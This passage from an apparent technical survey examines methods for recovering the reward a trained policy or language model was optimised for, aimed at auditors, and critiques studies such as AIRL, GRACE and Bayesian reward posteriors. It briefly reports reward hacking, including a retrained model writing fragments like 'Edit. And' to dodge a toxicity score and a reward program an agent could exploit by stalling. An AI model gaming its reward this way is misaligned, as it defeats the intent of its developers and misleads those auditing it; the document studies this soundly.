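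The number of responses she needs depends on how much the candidates' predicted log-ratios differ. For small differences, each response provides, on average, evidence in nats equal to half the variance of the difference. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across responses to a prompt, that is 0.005 nats per response, and reaching the robot's 8.2 nats takes about 1,600 responses. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it takes about 160,000. Choosing prompts where the predictions differ most takes far fewer responses than using ordinary prompts. If no prompt makes two candidates differ noticeably, she should report them as a group that the test can't separate.

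The size of the gap varies with the training method and the texts used to measure it. For the ten reward models, the gap narrowed to 6.1 versus 8.0 effective directions when the researchers measured it on the experts' own responses. For the group of four that largely agreed, the gap appeared only on the reference model's responses.

### Does better prediction separate reward from habit?

An imitator that predicts held-out data better than every candidate reward can also mislead an auditor into concluding that the policy acts out of habit. She might then alter the rewards in the imitator's input as a check and find that its predictions barely change. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (Xie, 2026) tested this kind of inference on simulated agents in which the role of reward was known exactly.

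The rewards in this study are part of the agent's observations: points that it sees after each choice and learns from during the task. In one task, an agent chose 200 times among four options whose payoffs drifted. Its choices depended on the values it had learned, with weight $w$, and on a fixed tendency to repeat or avoid its last choice, with weight $1 - w$. It also acted at random 10% of the time. In the other task, agents searched five-by-five maps where nearby squares had similar payoffs. They mixed reward-seeking with a tendency to stay near their last position. Xie used seven values of $w$ from 0 to 1 and trained separate predictors for each. The predictors were two kinds of small neural network (a GRU and a Transformer), a fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and a simple learning rule with two fitted parameters.

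He then gave each fixed predictor the agent's real choices paired with another agent's rewards. He compared the change in its predicted probabilities with the change in the true policy given the same input. The *response error* is half the sum of the absolute differences between these changes, and the prediction error is the average negative log-probability of the agent's next choice. The table shows the results for the drifting task at $w = 1$, where habit plays no direct part.

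| Predictor | Prediction error | Response error |
|---|---|---|
| True policy | 0.356 | 0 |
| Llama | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple learning rule | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The simple rule made the worst predictions, but its response to swapped rewards was the most like the real agent's. Swapping the rewards raised the true policy's prediction error by 2.07 nats, but raised Llama's by only 0.19 and the Transformer's by 0.08. The agent used only rewards, so treating the Transformer's response as a measure of the agent would lead to the false conclusion that rewards hardly mattered to it.

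If a model can imitate a policy without seeing rewards, that is poor evidence that the policy ignores rewards, because past choices already reflect past rewards. For example, an agent that has chosen the same option ten times in a row has probably been doing well with it. A Llama model trained without seeing any rewards had a prediction error of only 0.475, compared with 1.386 for random guessing.

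Better prediction did not always come with a worse response. On the maps at $w = 1$, Llama beat the simple rule on both measures, with a prediction error of 1.946 against 2.182 and a response error of 0.368 against 0.487. The real agents generalised from one square to its neighbours, which the simple rule can't do. Xie concludes that researchers have to check prediction and response separately. He fine-tuned Llama only once for each condition.

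Knowing the correct form of the policy helped a lot. When Xie fitted the true policy's formula to each agent's earlier choices on the maps, swapping the rewards raised the prediction error by 1.44 nats, compared with 1.50 for the policy with its true parameters. The fitted policy's response to the swap could be close to the true policy's even when its parameters were inaccurate. In the drifting task, between 85 and 97% of agents had several parameter settings that fitted exactly equally well, and at low values of $w$ the estimated weight could be far off.

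An auditor with access to the trained policy can change its inputs directly, as with the robot's coin, instead of experimenting on an imitator, but she has to choose the change carefully. In Xie's preliminary data, replacing the rewards with another agent's raised the true policy's prediction error by about 2.06 nats, but replacing them all with the constant 50 raised it by only 1.04. Deleting the rewards from the Transformer's input raised the Transformer's error by 0.26 nats even at $w = 0$, where the agents ignored rewards. The size of the effect depends on the kind of edit as well as the weight of the reward, so the auditor has to compare it with the effect expected from the same edit under each candidate reward.

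## How well does it recover known rewards of agents trained in simulated worlds?

Simulated agents offer the cleanest test of an inverse method because the researcher can train a policy on a known reward, hide that reward from the method, and then compare it with the reward the method recovers. She can also change the simulator and retrain the policy, which an outside auditor usually can't do. Several studies have only some of these advantages because their "expert" is a script that solves the task rather than a policy trained on a reward.

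### Adversarial rewards in a changed environment

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, trained its experts on a known reward. It compared a version of AIRL whose recovered reward could depend only on the state with one whose recovered reward could also depend on the action.

The smallest test had 16 states, 4 actions, random transitions and a reward of 1 for acting in one state. The state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant. The state-action version instead recovered roughly the expert's policy, expressed as the log-probability of each action. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and trained a new policy on each recovered reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while the one trained on the state-action reward was only slightly better than random.

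Potential shaping explains the difference. In a deterministic environment, the action determines the next state, so a reward that depends on state and action can include a full shaping term that affects behaviour only once the same action leads to a different state. A state-only reward cannot include such a term if the states are suitably linked. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward giving the right policy under every possible set of transitions must depend on the state alone.

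In the first of two larger tests, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, a wall forced it to go round on the left. The researchers then moved the wall so that only the right-hand route was open. The state-action rewards encouraged the now-blocked left-hand path. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently produced policies that reached the goal.

In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Under a new policy trained on the recovered state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. Measured with the true reward, this policy's average return was 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for one copied from the healthy ant. The recovered reward clearly encouraged moving forwards, but Fu and colleagues were generous to call the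 resulting behaviour "optimal or near-optimal", since its return was only 41% of that achieved by training on the true reward.

The state-only restriction can lower performance. On a simulated cheetah in an unchanged environment, the state-only version scored 892, the unrestricted version 1,840 and the expert 1,811. A state-only reward can't include a penalty for effort, for example, so the restriction only helps if the true reward depends only on the state.

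Later attempts to repeat the transfer results have had mixed success. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a related method on both tests and reported scores close to the expert's in all five trials. *f-IRL* (2020) used Fu and colleagues' own code for the ant but could not reproduce AIRL's published performance, so it quoted the published figure in its comparison.

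Results might vary partly because Fu and colleagues left open which reinforcement learning algorithm trains AIRL's learner. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two common choices, PPO and SAC, on mazes and ants. In the first group of tests, rewards recovered with PPO transferred better than those from any other method, whichever algorithm then trained the new policy. Rewards recovered with SAC transferred poorly, which both papers attribute to a failure to separate the reward fully from the environment. So a state-only reward isn't enough to ensure transfer in practice.

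### Rewards written as code

It is difficult to compare a neural network with the true reward by looking at it. GRACE, which Sapora and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, returns a Python program instead. The search works like this:

1. A language model reads a sample of expert trajectories and writes a first set of reward programs.
2. Each program gets a score for how well it separates expert states from other states, using AIRL's classifier loss.
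3. The search picks programs at random, favouring those with high scores. It gives the language model the code of each, along with some states that the program scored wrongly, and asks for a corrected version.
4. The 20 best programs survive, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 100 generations.
5. If needed, a new agent trains on the best program. Its trajectories join the non-expert examples, so that any loophole it found counts against the program in the next round.

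One benchmark was BabyAI, a set of small grid mazes with instructions such as "go to the red ball". A scripted bot provided the expert trajectories, and only the last state of each counted as an expert state. Sapora and colleagues report that eight expert trajectories per task were enough for perfect accuracy on held-out data in all 20 tasks, meaning every expert state scored higher than the non-expert ones.

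Perfect accuracy is easier to reach here than it sounds, because the non-expert states came from an untrained agent that rarely gets close to finishing a task. Many wrong rewards would also reach it. In a task with two doors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. In another, the agent had to move two balls into each other's rooms, and the program sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. The data contained no evidence about these details, because the expert always acted correctly and the untrained agent did almost nothing. Sapora and colleagues point out that a trajectory showing the relevant mistake would fix the problem. To get one, someone has to think of the mistake first, or a trained agent has to make it.

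They also trained new agents on the recovered programs and compared them with agents trained on the true reward and agents trained with GAIL, the older imitation method. The table shows the final agents' success rates.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 expert trajectories | GAIL, 2,000 expert trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
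| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Open a door given its location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Several tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

In two of these rows, the recovered reward trained a much better agent than the true one did, because the recovered programs give partial credit along the way, while the true reward arrives only when the agent finishes the task. The comparison with GAIL is less informative, since GAIL's reward model took images as input, whereas GRACE's programs could read the exact contents of each cell.

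The language model might also have seen BabyAI's source code during its own training. To check for this, the researchers designed three new tasks. In one, matching the door to the key, the recovered reward did less than half as well as the true one. In the other two, even the true reward produced success rates of only 9% and 0%, so we can't tell much from them about how good the recovered rewards are.

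Because the rewards are programs, we can read them to work out what they encourage. One published program for reaching an object gives 100 when the object is directly in front of the agent and $1/(1+d)$ otherwise, where $d$ is the distance to the object. An agent standing next to the object but facing away gets 0.5 per step. Success ends the episode, and at the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, delaying it by one step reduces the discounted value of the 100 by 0.1 but adds 0.5. The best plan is therefore to wait beside the object until the last possible step and then turn to face it, which would still count as success. The agent gains by waiting because the program rewards it for every step it spends near the object, rather than only for getting nearer, as potential shaping would.

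The second benchmark was MuJoCo, a physics simulator with walking and hopping bodies. Agents trained on the recovered programs earned 77% to 97% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. They earned 90% with the most complex body, a humanoid, while AIRL with 200 expert trajectories slightly exceeded 100%. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to reason about long lists of numbers.

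The published program for the one-legged hopper combines nine of the numbers that describe the hopper's state. In the usual layout of this task, one of them is forward speed, which the true reward also includes. Most of the others seem to describe how the expert's body tends to look compared with a learner's. The program is readable, but its comments need checking against the arithmetic. One comment describes a bonus for negative values of the first number, but the code subtracts 2.5 for each unit below zero and 2 for each unit above.

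GRACE also used a dozen or fewer human demonstrations per task to produce rewards for using the clock app on a simulated Android phone. The program for setting a timer gives the full reward once the digits match the requested time, even if the timer isn't running. A comment in the code records this choice, so anyone who disagrees can find and change it.

### Learning the map from behaviour to reward

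AIRL and GRACE both assume that the expert is good at its task. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues drop this assumption in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). They collect many tasks with known rewards, record how an agent behaves in each, and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. One part of the network turns a set of trajectories $T$ into a summary of the task. Another predicts the reward $R(s)$ from this summary and a state $s$. The network needs no explicit model of behaviour because it learns from the training examples how behaviour relates to reward.

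The theory behind the method is short. With unlimited training tasks, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean reward given the trajectories,

$$\bar{R}(s) = \mathbb{E}[R(s) \mid T].$$

Expected return is linear in the reward, so for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_R(\pi) \mid T\big] = J_{\bar{R}}(\pi).$$

A policy that is optimal for the mean reward is the best choice for someone who is unsure which reward is right. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method approaches this optimum if the network is flexible enough, the training finds the best fit, the labelled states cover the whole state space, and the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

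This guarantee concerns how to act. The mean may be a reward that the agent certainly doesn't have, as with the coin that was equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the delivery robot and so had a mean value of 0. An auditor who wants to know the training reward would therefore need to see the candidate rewards separately.

In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to either reach a point or pick up an object and place it somewhere. The researchers scripted demonstrations that were bad in various ways. In one set, the arm only gestured towards the goal and never touched the object. In another, it circled the goal's mirror image on the opposite side of the workspace. The network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. The researchers then trained new policies on the inferred rewards and measured how close they got to the goal. A score of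 0 means no progress from the starting distance, and 1 means being at the goal the whole time.

| Demonstrations | Task | True reward | Supervised reward inference | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Pick and place | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Circles around the mirror image | Reach | 0.96 | 0.93 | −1.58 |
| Circles around the mirror image | Pick and place | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

AIRL's score of −1.58 means its policies ended up much further from the goal than they started. We should expect this from a method that takes the demonstrations at face value. AIRL had no labelled tasks to learn from, so the comparison mostly shows how much those labels help.

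Random errors did more harm than systematic ones. If the arm always moves to the mirror image, the network can learn to reverse the mistake, but it can't recover information lost to noise. The method also needs plenty of labelled data for harder tasks. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the score fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for picking and placing.

Schwarzer and colleagues also ran their method on a benchmark that Rohin Shah and others published in 2019. The benchmark simulates planners with known biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, in a grid where seven cells carry a reward. The network received the agent's complete policy, as an auditor with access to a model's weights might. After training on 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards, it came close to the maximum score for every kind of planner. The network matched or beat an older method that first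 learns a model of the planner and then searches for a reward that fits.

The method is less useful to an auditor because it depends on the training distribution. A network trained on mirrored demonstrations would place the goal on the wrong side if she applied it to a competent robot. To use the method on a trained policy, she would have to train many other policies on known rewards, the way the original developer did, and hope that the unknown reward resembles one of hers. The reported experiments don't test this directly, since scripts and planning formulas produced all the behaviour.

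New policies sometimes found states that the labelled data didn't cover and to which the network wrongly gave a high reward. In the pick-and-place tasks, the network also tended to fit the large reward for success but not the smaller rewards for grasping, so policies trained on it often failed to pick up the object. A variant that predicted the goal's position, and so left no reward to exploit, did better with little data. With 80 training tasks, it scored 0.76 on picking and placing, compared with 0.50 for the original method with 10,000 labelled states per task. But the variant works only if someone already knows that the reward depends on a goal position.

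### Looking inside a learned reward network

Training a policy on a recovered reward reveals a flaw in that reward only if the policy exploits it. Another approach is to examine the reward network for shortcuts. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) tried three techniques. A saliency map shows how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in each pixel. An occlusion map shows how much the output changes when each region of the image is covered in turn. The third technique gives the network hand-made inputs that might never occur naturally, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in an unusual place.

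In a gridworld, the network received images of the state before and after each step. Saliency maps showed that its output depended mainly on the second image. The researchers were surprised and concluded that the network had probably learned to compute the reward differently from the true reward function. Such a shortcut can give correct rewards on ordinary steps but fail when the usual relationship between the two images no longer holds. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and hand-made inputs to test them, although making those inputs takes longer.

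Potential shaping can make a reward harder to inspect by spreading one simple reward over many steps. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore convert a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before displaying it. For the robot in the three-room corridor, this would replace the penalties for stepping back with the single reward for docking. Jenner and Gleave found that the simplified rewards were often significantly easier to read. The simplest equivalent may still not be the training reward, since a developer might actually have penalised stepping back.

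### What each study counts as success

These studies all report some success in recovering rewards, but they measure different things.

| Study | Source of the behaviour | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, 16 states | Optimal policy for a known reward | Recovered reward equals the true one up to a constant |
| Fu and colleagues, maze and ant | Policy trained on a known reward | True return of a new policy in a changed environment |
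| Sapora and colleagues, BabyAI | Scripted bot | Expert states score higher than others, and new agents complete the task |
| Schwarzer and colleagues, robot arm | Deliberately bad scripts | New policies get close to the goal |
| Schwarzer and colleagues, grid | Planners with known biases | True return of a plan made with the inferred reward |

Only the smallest experiment compares the inferred reward directly with the known one. The others measure the behaviour that the inferred reward produces, which can look right even when much of the reward is wrong. In the grid with seven rewarded cells, an inferred reward that identified the best cell and missed the other six could still score close to the maximum, because a good plan may never visit those six. Using the inferred reward in a changed environment is a harder test, and the state-action version of AIRL failed it in the maze.

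The true reward is known in all of these simulations, so researchers could also measure how far the recovered reward is from it, using a distance such as STARC. For the disabled ant, this would help show how much of the missing 59% of the return came from errors in the recovered reward and how much came from training the new policy.

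## What has it recovered from language models trained on a known reward?

Three linked studies ran the same kind of test on language models, mostly with a known reward for low toxicity. In each, a separate network scored each text's toxicity, and reinforcement learning used the score to make a small language model less toxic. The studies then used inverse reinforcement learning to try to recover the score from examples of text.

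### A toxicity reward from two small models

*Insights from the Inverse*, by Joselowitz and colleagues, used two models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their recovered reward $\hat R$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the original model's text embedding. The method takes a text $o^+$ from the detoxified model and a text $o^-$ from the original, and computes the reward difference $x = \hat R(o^+) - \hat R(o^-)$. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

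$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \max(-x,\, -2x),$$

so a pair in the wrong order counts twice as heavily as one in the right order.

In the main experiment, however, the texts came from Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments that people had already labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Each round drew from a pool of 1,500 comments, using 50 toxic ones in place of the original model's output and 50 non-toxic ones in place of the detoxified model's. The hypothesis was therefore partly built into the labels, because a reward fitted to separate toxic from non-toxic texts will detect toxicity whatever reward the developers used.

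The recovered rewards detected toxicity. Joselowitz and colleagues report that the reward for the 70M model classified 84.15% of comments correctly and the reward for the 410M model 88.52%. Their breakdown of the 500 test comments gives lower overall accuracies of 74.6% and 84.6%. The 70M reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic comments but only 50% of the toxic ones. The 410M reward correctly classified 74.0% of the non-toxic comments and 95.2% of the toxic ones.

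Part of the gap may come from the threshold. The breakdown appears to count any score above zero as non-toxic, and even toxic comments averaged about 1 under the 70M reward. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the policy, so the data can't determine where zero should be. An auditor should compare the scores of two texts and ignore their signs.

The recovered 410M reward and the true reward gave the same verdict on 72.0% of the test comments. Only the recovered reward was right on 14.6%, and only the true reward was right on 13.4%, which implies that the true reward was right about 83% of the time. Two detectors with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 73% of comments. So the recovered reward learned to recognise toxic comments, but there is no sign that it picked up the true reward's mistakes. An auditor would most want to find those mistakes, because they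 are the part of the reward that nobody intended.

Small edits to the comments support the same conclusion. When the researchers paraphrased a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia page, the true reward barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28, but the 70M reward fell from 14.29 to 6.62 and the 410M reward from 18.28 to 7.75. When they removed an insult from the end of another comment, the true reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, but the 70M reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

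Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the original models on the recovered rewards. The table shows how often the retrained models wrote toxic text in response to RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke it. The last column is for rewards recovered after a failed detoxification run.

| Model | Before training | True reward | Recovered reward | Recovered after failed training |
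|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

For the 70M model, the recovered reward worked as well as the true one. We can learn much less from the 410M result, because the true reward itself lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

The failed runs are a useful control because training had hardly changed how toxic the models' outputs were, which left little to recover. The method didn't produce a convincing toxicity reward from these runs. The reward recovered from the 70M model classified every test comment as non-toxic, and the one from the 410M model recognised only 18.4% of the toxic comments.

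The 60 rounds of fitting also produced 60 versions of the 70M reward. Eight of them classified comments about equally well but distributed their scores differently. Some gave toxic text large penalties, and others gave non-toxic text large bonuses. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a practitioner can choose the version that suits the task. That makes sense for someone who wants to train a new model, but an auditor wants to know which reward the developer used. Some of the variety is also superficial, because a penalty for toxic text and an equal bonus for non-toxic text differ only by a constant.

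### Giving more weight to the failures

Most pairs of texts are easy to put in order, and another easy pair adds little information. *Learning from Failures* (2025) concentrates on the hard ones. It defines a *failure* as a pair that the current reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. The fitting procedure then works as follows:

1. Fit a reward to all the pairs.
2. Find the failures, either by checking against true labels or, without labels, by taking the pairs with the smallest margins.
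3. Give the failures extra weight in the loss, or require a larger margin for them, and fit again.
4. Repeat. In the version without labels, the share of pairs that count as failures falls from 20% to zero over 100 rounds.

The extra weight starts at 10 and decays. This time the pairs came from the models themselves. For each of 20,000 toxic prompts, the researchers paired a completion from the original model with one from the detoxified model. They used four models from three families, with 135 million to 410 million parameters. The reward was a small network on top of a separate text encoder.

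The table gives the results for the 410M model. F1 and AUC measure how well the recovered reward separates the two models' texts, and higher is better. The last column is a version of the STARC distance from the true reward, computed from the scores of individual texts, and lower is better. It ranges from 0 to 2, and two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.4 apart.

| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
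|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures without labels | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures without labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

In the table in *Learning from Failures*, the version that uses true labels to find the failures has the smallest distance from the true reward, 0.628, but a real auditor wouldn't have those labels. The version without labels classifies best but is further from the true reward than either standard method. The paper's text contradicts the table by saying that the version without labels has the smallest distance.

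This is plausibly because the version without labels treats almost equal scores as a failure and pushes them apart, even when both completions are harmless and the true reward also scores them almost equally. The researchers acknowledge that a small margin can reflect real ambiguity. They also found that when few pairs contrasted a toxic text with a non-toxic one, their method did no better than the standard ones and sometimes slightly worse.

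Giving misordered pairs more weight can reverse the inferred reward when behaviour is noisy. Suppose the detoxified model wrote the politer text in 75 of 100 pairs. A reward for politeness misorders the other 25. If each of those counts ten times, they outweigh the rest by 250 to 75, and the fit would favour rudeness. Letting the weight decay limits this effect.

The method did better in retraining. A 360M model retrained on the failure-aware reward wrote toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. On 10,000 Jigsaw comments, only the failure-aware reward was right in 1,001 cases, and only the standard one was right in 457. So the reward is useful for making a model less toxic, since it only has to score toxic text low enough to do that.

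The study also offers a proof that focusing on failures makes the reward less ambiguous. For maximum margin, it shows that requiring a margin of $M_{\text{fail}}$ on failures, instead of the smaller $M$, leaves fewer possible weight vectors. But this excludes only small versions of each reward and doesn't rule out any ranking of texts. Multiplying any weights that met the old requirement by $M_{\text{fail}}/M$ increases every margin by the same factor, so the new weights meet the stricter requirement and rank all texts exactly as before. For maximum entropy, the proof shows that fewer rewards stay below a given loss when failures count more, but counting every pair twice would have the same effect without adding any information.

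### A distribution over rewards

Both studies return a single reward with no indication of how uncertain it is. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, which Bou and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, return a probability distribution instead. The reward is $R_\theta(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is the language model's embedding of the text $o$. The analyst starts with a normal prior for every weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The probability of each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons:

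$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\alpha\, \theta \cdot (\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))\big)}.$$

Bou and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the trained model "prefers" $o^+$. Under the closed form for KL-regularised training, with $\alpha\theta = w/\beta$, the same formula is more literally the probability that $o^+$ came from the trained model and $o^-$ from the original.

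The exact posterior has no simple formula, so they approximate it with a *mean-field* normal distribution, which gives each weight its own mean and variance but ignores correlations between weights. They split the pairs into five equal parts and process them in turn, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The tests covered models from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For most of them, reinforcement learning with a known toxicity classifier had reduced toxic continuations from 12–26% to 2% or less. Bou and colleagues also tried a reward for helpfulness on the two Llama models.

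| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUC for single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Nobody could order every pair correctly, because the two models often write equally harmless text. If 26% of the original model's texts are toxic and 2% of the trained model's are, a reward that depends only on whether a text is toxic would order about 62% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half. The recovered reward does better. It may reflect finer differences in the classifier's score, or other changes that training made to the model's style, but we can't tell which from the accuracy.

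The calibration results need some caution. For the 1B model, Bou and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.053 for pairs, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A pair in the wrong order has a squared gap of at least 0.25, so with 24.8% of pairs in the wrong order, the score can't be below 0.062. The reported score and the 24.8% must come from different pairs, or the score uses a different version of the formula.

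Bou and colleagues also used the posterior to flag texts on which the reward is unreliable. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the completions to those prompts had a more uncertain reward. The variance of the reward distinguished these completions from the others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, whereas the toxicity score did little better than chance. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data.

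That correlation follows largely from the formula. With a mean-field posterior, the variance of a text's reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \phi_j(o)^2.$$

The researchers standardised the features so that the average training text is at zero, so this sum is a weighted squared distance from that average. It would flag unusual texts even if the analyst used only the prior and no pairs. It is therefore a reasonable detector of unusual text, but it doesn't show whether the inferred reward is right for ordinary text.

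In the last test, they retrained the original 1B model using the posterior mean as the reward. With the mean from the first round, the model hacked the reward by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words. With the means from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This is good evidence that the later means were better training rewards, but the retraining used only the mean, so it doesn't test whether the distribution around it was accurate.

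### Does a shrinking posterior make the reward identifiable?

The posterior narrows over the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues present as evidence that non-identifiability is being reduced. They measure the narrowing by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior's volume shrinks. For a mean-field posterior, the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the variances.

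That volume reflects both sampling error, which shrinks with more pairs, and ambiguity that no number of pairs would remove. If a combination of features never differs between the two texts of a pair, the likelihood doesn't depend on its weight, and the exact posterior along that direction stays equal to the prior. The log-determinant still falls with more pairs, because the posterior narrows in all the other directions.

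The delivery robot shows both effects. All weight vectors along a line fit its three routes equally well. Suppose the analyst starts with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight and approximates the posterior as normal.

| Runs | Log-determinant, exact | Log-determinant, mean-field | Uncertainty of step weight, exact | Uncertainty of step weight, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
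| 100 | −7.5 | −10.4 | 0.34 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | −16.6 | −24.0 | 0.33 | 0.008 |

The exact log-determinant keeps falling even after the uncertainty of the step weight stops at a third. The mean-field version is worse because it can't represent correlations between the weights. The three weights change together along the undetermined direction, but the mean-field version sets each weight's variance as if the other two were known. After 10,000 runs, the analyst would report a step weight of about 0.24, give or take 0.016, when the true weight is −0.50.

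The posterior would shrink even if the data were meaningless. At the optimum of the objective that Bou and colleagues maximise, each round changes the variance of weight $j$ according to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{old}}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1 - p_i)\big]\, \big(\Delta\phi_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for pair $i$ and $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ is the difference in feature $j$ between its two texts. Nothing on the right can be negative, so no variance can grow. Bou and colleagues suggest that an expanding posterior would warn of conflicting data or a misspecified reward, but with a fully optimised fit the warning could never appear. If someone shuffled the pairs so that either text was equally likely to carry the label $o^+$, the best weights would be near zero and every $p_i$ near one half. That is where $p_i(1 - p_i)$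 is largest, so the posterior would typically shrink faster than with real data.

On the 1B model, the log-determinant was −897 after five rounds and −196 after a single round, with similar accuracy. If the single round used all the pairs, exact Bayesian updating would have given the same posterior both ways, so the difference must come from the approximation or from how long the fit ran. If it used a fifth of them, the five rounds simply had more data.

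Llama-3.2-1B represents a text with 2,048 numbers, so the drop of 701 is also spread over 2,048 weights and makes the typical standard deviation only about 16% smaller. The 8B model's value is lower, at −1,285, but that model has 4,096 weights. If both fits started from the same prior, the 8B model's weights were individually less certain than the 1B model's.

An auditor can check for ambiguity more directly by computing the matrix $\sum_i \Delta\phi_i \Delta\phi_i^\top$ and looking at its eigenvalues. The pairs hardly vary in directions with eigenvalues near zero, so the posterior there mostly reflects her prior. A covariance matrix that includes the correlations between 2,048 weights has about two million distinct entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. She can then draw several rewards from the full posterior and look for texts that they rank differently.

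### Reading a reward for every token

All three studies score whole texts. Another approach reads a reward for each token from the model's own output. A network that generates text gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and an exponential formula turns the logits into probabilities. Maximum causal entropy turns values into probabilities in the same way, so one can treat the logits as soft values $Q(s, a)$, with $\alpha = 1$. The reward is then

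$$r(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$ and $V(s')$ is its soft value, computed from the next set of logits. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already extracted rewards from language models with a related method, which adds a term linking successive values to ordinary next-token training. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that the logits of any model trained to predict the next token are optimal values for a particular IRL objective. The proof assumes that near-optimal experts wrote the training text.

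A token's reward still isn't unique, again because of potential shaping. Adding 5 to every logit that follows "The sky is" doesn't change the model's probabilities or its training loss, but it lowers the reward for "is" by 5 and raises the reward for whatever token comes next by 5.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, avoid having to choose by starting from models fine-tuned on example answers, in which a token's log-probability is already a shaped version of its reward. The log-probability has two faults when used directly as a reward. First, log-probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens lower the total and very short answers score best. Second, as *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) discusses, a model rewarded for its own confidence drifts towards trivial text, because the most predictable word is always the safest choice. That paper corrects this second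 fault by comparing a specialised model with a general one.

Li and colleagues also use a comparison. They save a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning and define the reward of a token as

$$\hat r(s, a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s),$$

which is the log-ratio with the half-trained copy as the reference policy. In their example, a worker earns \$10 an hour, and 1.2 times that for five hours of overtime. The researchers changed the correct calculation, 5 × 1.2 × 10, to 5 × 2.2 × 10. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little on most other tokens.

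They then used this reward to further train four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the new models' answers to those of the fine-tuned models in 55 to 67% of comparisons on three benchmarks. Without the half-trained copy, the figure fell to between 40 and 51%. So the token rewards contain useful information. But the fine-tuned models had learned from example answers, and no training code had computed a reward for them. The recovered rewards are therefore rationalising rewards in the strict sense, because there was no original reward to compare them with.

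### What a fitted reward adds to the log-ratio

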